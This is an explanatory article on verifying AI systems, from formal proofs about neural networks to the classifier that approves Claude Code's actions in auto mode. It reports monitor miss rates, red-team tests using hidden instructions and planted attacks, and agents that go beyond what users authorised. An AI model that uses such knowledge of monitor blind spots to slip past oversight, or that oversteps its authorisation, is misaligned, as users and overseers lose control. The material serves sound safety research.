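# Verifying AI systems with software: how automated verifiers work, and what they can and cannot take over from human oversight

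## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

To verify a system is to check whether it has a stated property. Engineers and computer scientists have used software to do this for decades. A chip designer, for instance, gives a program a circuit design and a rule the circuit must obey, and the program either finds a case that breaks the rule or proves that none exists. Researchers would like to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) systems because these are harder to inspect than ordinary programs, whose instructions a person can read. The behaviour of a trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and AI agents, depends on millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and that nobody can read as rules.

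A verifier is the person, program or other AI model that does the checking. The term causes some confusion because it covers both a theorem prover and a chatbot that grades another chatbot's answers, which have little else in common.

### The four parts of a verifier

Any verifier involves something to check, a specification that states exactly what property it should have, some evidence and a verdict. Formal verification, in the strict sense, means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a formal verifier that takes in a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the verifier usually supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools also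 support a yes with a certificate, which is evidence, such as a proof, that someone else can check without repeating the original search.

Verification depends on a model of the environment, which is easy to overlook. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) expresses the result of a verification as a conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. If φ is false, even a flawless proof of that conditional doesn't guarantee ψ. Seshia and colleagues think that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables φ would have to include.

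The property to be verified is also hard to specify. Their example is the part of the car that tells people from other objects, since it is hard to define mathematically what it means for that part to work. They suggest specifying the whole car instead, with a requirement that can be stated mathematically, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object while it moves. The proof must still account for the learned part, because the car can only keep its distance from objects it has detected.

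### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never passes something that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it passes everything that has it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms using sets. For a given programming problem, let Y be the set of programs that solve it correctly and Z the set of programs that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound for that problem if Z ⊆ Y and complete if Y ⊆ Z. Either property is easy to achieve on its own, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

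Their example of an unsound verifier is a set of tests. Suppose the task is to write a program that decides whether a whole number is prime, and the only test is whether the program returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for every other number passes, but it is wrong about every other prime, including 5 and 7.

Wilf and colleagues contrast this with Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs by translating the program and its specification into logical formulas and passing these to an automatic solver. Verus is sound, but only relative to the specification and only if its trusted base works correctly. The trusted base is everything the verdict depends on, including Verus itself, the solver and the machine they run on. Verus is also incomplete. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no general-purpose analysis of programs can be both sound and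 complete, so Verus rejects some correct programs until the programmer adds annotations that help complete the proof.

For many verifiers, it is more useful to give errors as rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a verifier lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags. A sound verifier has a miss rate of zero, and a complete verifier has a false-alarm rate of zero. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of proof tools for neural networks, defines the two terms in a similar way. Other works define them by what a verifier rejects, which swaps their meanings. In *Testing by Dualization* (2022), a "rejection-sound" checker rejects only faulty behaviour, which makes it complete in the sense above. In the seminar notes of TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a complete verifier finds every fault, which makes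 it sound in the sense above.

### Whether the specification is the right one

All of this assumes that the specification is correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?").

Software can do much of the work of checking that a system meets its specification. Checking that the specification captures what people want is harder to automate, because nobody has a formal statement of what people want to compare it with. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cleaning robot, whose requirement should be about how clean the floor is, not how much dirt the robot cleans up. A robot with the wrong requirement could satisfy it by repeatedly dumping out its dust and collecting it again.

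Experts miss errors of this kind. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". Automated analysis found that an empty list satisfied it, so a program that just returned an empty list could have come with a valid proof. The specification had a one-way condition where it needed a two-way one. Roughly, it required everything in the output to belong there, but didn't require the output to include everything that belonged.

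Some specifications also contain limits that somebody has to choose, because engineering alone can't determine them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI regulation, under which a public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations (in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise) over which the system must behave consistently.

People who work on AI governance also use "verification" to mean checking a system that somebody else controls and wants to reassure you about. The talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes this from interrogating a system that you control. When somebody else controls the system, the evidence has to show, among other things, that the system you are shown is the one they actually run.

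### What testing leaves open

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them, which means running them on many inputs and examining the outputs. *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) notes that a tester can try every case only with very simple systems, such as circuits without memory that have a finite set of inputs. For any larger system, testing covers only a sample of the possible cases.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The "rule of three" approximates this upper bound as 3/n after n trials without a failure.

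Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to public sets of test prompts for AI models. A model that passes 520 prompts without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, and one that passes 2,100 could still have a rate of 0.14%. Such tests can give real evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but they are too small for rarer ones. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

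Even the 0.3% bound depends on the trials being independent, and test prompts often are not, because people write them in families from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 1,000 trials count as about 290 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 1%.

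More importantly, the calculation also assumes that later inputs resemble the tests. If they don't, 1,000 clean trials put no limit on the failure rate in use, because the system may fail on a kind of input that is rare in testing but common in use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came only from ordinary users, though. Real attackers may write prompts much closer to the test sets, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of their prompts that would settle the question.

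Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, instead put an upper bound on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They update the bound after every session. The method works like a gambler who bets that this probability is below some level, winning a little at each session without a new kind of failure and losing at each session with one. Once the winnings are large enough, the data have ruled out any probability above that level. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the bound stays valid however often the developer looks at it and whenever the developer decides to stop.

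The method still needs a lot of data. In an experiment on records of real coding-agent sessions, with a true label for every session, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to push the bound below 10%. When an automated labeller did much of the labelling, the number of true labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943 because the method had to correct for the labeller's mistakes. The guarantee can still hold if later tasks differ from the test tasks, but only if the developer knows how much more or less often each task will come up in use than in testing. This is hard to know for a product that the public has not yet tried.

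### Why checking can be easier than finding

A straightforward way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 is to try dividing it by each prime in turn, up to its square root, which is just under 90. The first 22 primes fail and the 23rd, 83, works. A quicker way is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Both methods give 83 × 97, and checking that answer takes one multiplication.

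The pair of factors is a certificate. Someone can check it without trusting the person who found it or knowing how they found it. Certificates are appealing for AI because an untrusted system can do the hard search and a small, trusted program can check the result.

Nobody knows of a certificate like that for the claim "this AI is safe", which has no exact statement. Even an exact replacement, such as "the system never sends a password to an outsider", covers every input and every situation, whereas the claim about 8,051 concerned a single pair of numbers. One input that makes the system fail is enough to certify that it is unsafe, since anyone can run that input again, but no single run can certify that the system is safe.

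A proof can cover all inputs at once, as Verus's proofs about programs do. But a proof about a large neural network would have to account for its billions of numbers, and people have found little structure in them that a proof could use. If the AI acts on its surroundings, the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect those surroundings. Researchers have produced certificates for narrower claims about AI systems, and much of the research consists of finding claims that are narrow enough to prove but still worth proving.

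### Yampolskiy's classification

Yampolskiy (2016) argued in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that mathematicians had studied proofs closely but neglected the verifiers that check them. He proposed sorting verifiers by domain, type and property. A journal version of the paper followed in 2017.

| Basis | Examples of classes |
|---|---|
| Domain: what it checks | Software; the behaviour of AI systems; scientific theories; solutions that come with a quickly checkable certificate |
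| Type: what it is | A mathematician; the mathematical community; a proof-checking program; a person together with a program; a hypothetical "oracle" free of the usual limits of computation; a superintelligent AI |
| Property: how it works | Probabilistic (grows more confident as it examines more of a proof); gradual (gives the percentage of statements it can already guarantee); axiomatically correct (others accept its verdict without reasons); self-verifying |

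The classes include both working tools, such as the proof-checking programs mathematicians use, and purely theoretical ones, such as the oracle. Yampolskiy notes that proof-checking programs follow long chains of deduction more reliably than people do, but that people are better at seeing the argument as a whole.

His "AI-Verifier" falls somewhere in between. He defines it as a software verifier that can check the behaviour of intelligent systems "in novel environments unknown at the time of design". This is very demanding, because formal verification as Seshia and colleagues describe it starts from a model of the environment, while an AI-Verifier would have to check behaviour in environments that nobody had modelled. Yampolskiy offers no working example and treats self-improving software as a particular challenge, so the entry is better read as naming a goal. He also asks who verifies the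 verifier, and uses the resulting regress to argue against certainty in general.

### What there is to check, and two ways of checking it

A verifier can examine the trained network, each output or action as the system produces it, or the container, which is the technical isolation that limits what the system can reach. A verdict on the network is so hard to get because it could cover everything the network will later do. A verifier checking a single output can often ignore how the network produced it, as with the factors of 8,051, but its verdict covers only that output. The container is mostly ordinary software and hardware, which is what people have been verifying the longest, but a proof about it doesn't establish what the AI will try to do inside.

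Verifiers can also be divided, independently of this first division, into those that prove and those that judge. A verifier that proves gives verdicts that hold without exception as long as its assumptions do. One that judges, such as a person who approves an AI's actions, weighs the evidence and is right some fraction of the time.

| What is checked | By proof or exact rule | By judgement |
|---|---|---|
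| Trained network | Tools that prove a property of the network for a whole range of inputs | Automated auditors: AI systems that probe another model for faults, usually before release |
| Output or action | Programs that check a proof or enforce fixed rules | Monitors: programs or models that examine an AI's actions or reasoning while it works |
| Container | Proofs about the software that isolates the system | Specialists who look for weaknesses in it |

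*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) has a finer scale. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, and level 2 is a standardised set of tests. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning the true probability is never higher than the bound. In a formal proof that bound is zero, but only relative to the world model. Under this proposal, strong guarantees require level 8 or above, which excludes nearly everything in the right-hand column.

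The advantage of judging verifiers is that they can work without a formal specification. A monitor can look for "suspicious" behaviour even if nobody has defined the word. But its error rates come from tests. If a monitor catches all of 1,000 harmful test cases, its miss rate may still be 0.3%, and that figure holds only while later harmful cases resemble the tested ones. They would not resemble them if an AI searched for cases the monitor misses.

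## Can software replace the person who approves an AI's actions?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software for its user and can run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. It can ask the user for permission before taking a step that might do damage. The user then acts as a verifier, judging the step from little more than a command on the screen and what they remember of the task. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving this job to a second AI model. Whether that model can replace the user depends on what the user was contributing.

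### What a human overseer contributes

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its behaviour calls for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

A person who approves an agent's commands may detect errors, such as a command that would delete the wrong folder. They also decide what is wanted, which differs from detecting errors because a command can work perfectly and still be something nobody asked for. They have the authority to stop the agent, and they are accountable, so others can later ask them why they allowed a command. Tests can show whether a program detects errors better than a person does, but detecting errors better would not make the program accountable.

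Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires "natural persons" to oversee systems classed as high-risk, which would not normally include a coding assistant. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, guard against relying on it too much, and intervene, override, reverse or disregard what it produces. A program could help with most of these tasks, but even a very accurate one could not meet the requirement on its own, because the Act requires people to do the overseeing.

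*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and others proposed. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own behaviour (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job well. A user facing the two-hundredth approval prompt of the day can still refuse, but may have neither the knowledge to recognise a bad command nor the energy to look for one. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can then create an illusion of control, and that the overseer may be blamed for failures that designers or organisations caused.

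### Why people stop reading the prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention caused by repeated requests for approval. One can occur without the other, since a user who distrusts an agent can still tire of its prompts. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to oversee it, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

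Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless and wanted.

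However, in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). The share was highest for access to the internet and other outside services, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

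Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and the respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid panel, so they may not be typical. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, which may mean that people check better when they have something concrete to examine.

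Even a person who checks an AI's work may miss errors. Faas and colleagues gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm work with an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save on aquarium visits by buying annual passes. The person and the agent together got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

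The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another group of twelve people. Participants found errors faster with the new display but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results give little reason to expect that a clearer display alone will make users reliable verifiers.

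### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code that replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action should go ahead. It is therefore a monitor with the power to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the route an action takes, and the product's documentation fills in the fixed rules:

1. Fixed rules come first. An organisation can forbid certain actions outright, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks these before it consults the classifier, whatever the user wants. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that no mode approves automatically, including recognised commands to delete critical folders.
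2. Claude Code lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user has specifically allowed. It sets aside any permission so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
3. It lets through edits to files inside the project folder, because version control, the system that records changes to a project, allows the user to review them later.
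4. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes most commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the starting of further agents.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent issues. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might give a persuasive but false reason why an action is safe. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent if something looks like an attempt to hijack it.

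If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, a classifier that can't see the agent's messages or the tool results can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. But when Anthropic let the classifier see them, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the user's words to judge what the user wanted, just as a human approver would.

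It then works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without writing out its reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The rules cover more than twenty kinds of action to block, a few exceptions, and how to interpret the user's intent. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. People can adjust the rules, and they also specify which websites, storage and code repositories belong to them, because the classifier cannot otherwise identify what counts as "outside".

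When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If it is running unattended, it ends the process instead.

This arrangement brings the person back only when the classifier has been blocking actions. The fallback can stop an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions, but it doesn't help the user catch those the classifier wrongly allows, because they run without a prompt.

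### The error rates at launch

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, which it used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside.

| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on artificial data leaks |
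|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, which matters a great deal to users, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. If harmful actions are rare enough, most of the actions that even this classifier blocks will still be harmless.

The 17% is the least certain number in the table. It represents about nine misses out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic also took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no dangerous actions that escaped everyone's notice.

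In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, for instance that a command would overwrite the project's history, but misjudged what the user had authorised. The user had said something that sounded like approval, or had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier wrongly treated this as covering the new action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but none of the changes did more good than harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, also warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier had too little information about the environment.

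So the classifier was better at detecting danger than at deciding what the user wanted. Anthropic concluded at the time that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had switched off every prompt, but arguably worse for people who carefully approved each action.

### A test with 1,053 people

By August, Anthropic had tested how careful people were in practice. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

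The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6, so both blocked 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

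Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, a catch rate of 89.6%. This is only 0.6 percentage points higher than with the classifier alone.

That is less than one would expect even from such inattentive reviewers. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16, but they caught only 6. The most likely explanation is that these commands were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous. This overlap made the testers less useful as a second check, because a second verifier adds most when it fails on different cases from the first.

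Fatigue explains part of the result, but not most of it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even early on, testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", failed to see what the command would do, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

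### Does it follow that the person can go?

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to justify a commercial decision, so the details of the design matter more than usual. Testers had none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose company's database was at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make them more careful. Higher stakes may not lead to closer review, however. Wu and colleagues found that developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

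Each tester saw only one planted command, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few dozen, many of the classifier's 937 blocks would be of the same command, so they would count as far fewer than 937 independent successes. Anthropic also doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a verifier can raise its catch rate by blocking more actions. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that the classifier wasn't overblocking, but Anthropic measured it on an earlier version and on different actions.

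The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", so the study mainly tested error detection. It tested much less of what the classifier had done badly at in March, which was judging whether the user had agreed to a plainly dangerous action. Developers are better placed to judge that than testers working on somebody else's project, because they know what they meant.

The study supports the conclusion that a typical person clicking through prompts adds very little to this classifier, but it doesn't show that this is true of a careful person. If a reviewer could catch half of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the combined catch rate would rise to 94.5%. To find those commands, however, the reviewer would have to read everything the classifier had allowed, nearly all of it harmless in ordinary use, and that work produces approval fatigue.

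Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the people and tasks in the two groups may have differed, and an AI model graded the harm.

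Outside companies also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were meant to find the classifier's weak points. But ordinary use isn't necessarily easier, because the 17% in March came from agents that were only trying to be helpful, and consent is hardest to judge in those cases.

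Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in material the agent reads could lead it to do harm. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, are more useful as evidence about automated approval. Against that model, 19% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.8% succeeded when OpenAI's automated reviewer was checking its actions.

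*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and writing policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. This independent result fits Anthropic's finding about how readily people approve, although it doesn't repeat the comparison of 1,053 testers with one classifier. It also counts against replacing approval prompts with rules that users write beforehand.

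### The decisions that stay with people

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual permission prompts, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer another approach, and the classifier's only evidence of that preference is what they have typed. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they asked developers why they interrupted their agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

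This suggests that people could approve the plan while software checks the individual steps, but a sensible plan can hide bad execution. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and did best with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent was working, which no plan approved at the start could have allowed for.

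Past approvals are also an unreliable guide to what people want. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. A classifier trained on such approvals could learn to approve actions just as carelessly. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

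The user can still stop the agent in auto mode, but it becomes harder to use that authority well. Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to leave an agent working for hours. If the classifier then blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code hands the decision to a user who may not have been following the work. Gaube and colleagues point out that a safe handover requires the person taking over to understand the situation.

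Accountability is clearest for actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. To take such an action, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally, so the decision is clearly theirs. Responsibility for the actions it does approve is more spread out, because the user accepted the setting, an administrator may have chosen it for them, and Anthropic built the classifier.

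Many users will be in auto mode because it is the default, not because they chose it. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, though non-interactive runs and a configuration for health data still started in manual mode. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It noted that its published data were specifically about Claude Code, so the tester study does not directly measure how well automated approval works in the other apps.

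Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. Users have to recognise which changes are high-stakes and review them more attentively than most of the testers did. Under auto mode, they will have had less practice at this.

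## Can a trained neural network be proved safe?

A proof about a trained network would cover a whole range of inputs at once, with no miss rate to estimate, whereas a classifier that approves an agent's actions checks them one at a time and gets some wrong. The network is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). For a chosen set X of inputs and a chosen set Y of outputs that count as safe, the proof must show that f(x) is in Y for every x in X.

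For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs only slightly from a particular photo of a stop sign, and Y every output that ranks "stop sign" above the other labels. Testing can't cover every image in a set like X. Seshia and colleagues point out that there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits.

A proof is possible because networks consist of simple parts. Most of the networks that researchers have verified alternate between taking weighted sums of their inputs and passing each sum through a function such as ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

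### A proof by hand

Consider a tiny network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and an output y is safe if y ≤ 1.5. Every output is safe, because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. But a verifier has to prove this from the network's individual parts.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The bound is correct but loose because it allows for both ReLUs reaching 1 together, when one reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1.

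Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) = 0 and y is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and y is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every allowed x, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim holds.

Another method gets the same answer without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs with these lines gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel because this method keeps track of how both ReLUs depend on x, a connection that is lost with interval bounds.

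In larger networks the straight lines are often too loose as well, so the best current tools try them first and split the problem into smaller cases where they fail. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that approximate methods can make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are so loose, but says that they work well in practice.

### Why the cases multiply

When the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, the verifier can split the problem into two cases. If n ReLUs need splitting independently, there can be 2^n cases. Each case is easy because the whole network is linear once every ReLU has a fixed state, but 300 ReLUs could produce about 2 × 10^90 cases.

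*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name that avoids many of these splits. The solver treats the network and the opposite of the desired property as a list of constraints, and looks for an input that satisfies all of them. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. The solver builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, repairs these mismatches as it goes, and splits a ReLU only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image networks, notes that splitting is often unnecessary.

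Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and finding such an algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them.

Verifying neural networks is connected to other hard problems such as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up one such term for each condition, and the total is 0 exactly when every condition holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make the total 0, so the network adds ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. A verifier that could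 always decide quickly whether such a network can output 0 would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A counterexample is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but no known kind of safety proof is always short. A complete verifier would still eventually determine whether any given network is safe, whereas no verifier can do this for every program.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest for these tools. Four tools solved every problem in one set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

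### From aircraft to image classifiers

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set during training). Each network takes in five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. One of the ten properties they checked is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

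In the original work, checking a property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. These proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Proving that following the advice keeps the aircraft apart would also require a world model of how the aircraft move.

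The competition has grown since Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the sets show how much the problems vary:

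| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Proved / counterexample / unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | One label throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Acceptable advice throughout a range of situations | 116 seconds | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to every pixel | 100 seconds | 123 / 0 / 77 |
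| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 480 seconds | 0 / 36 / 9 |
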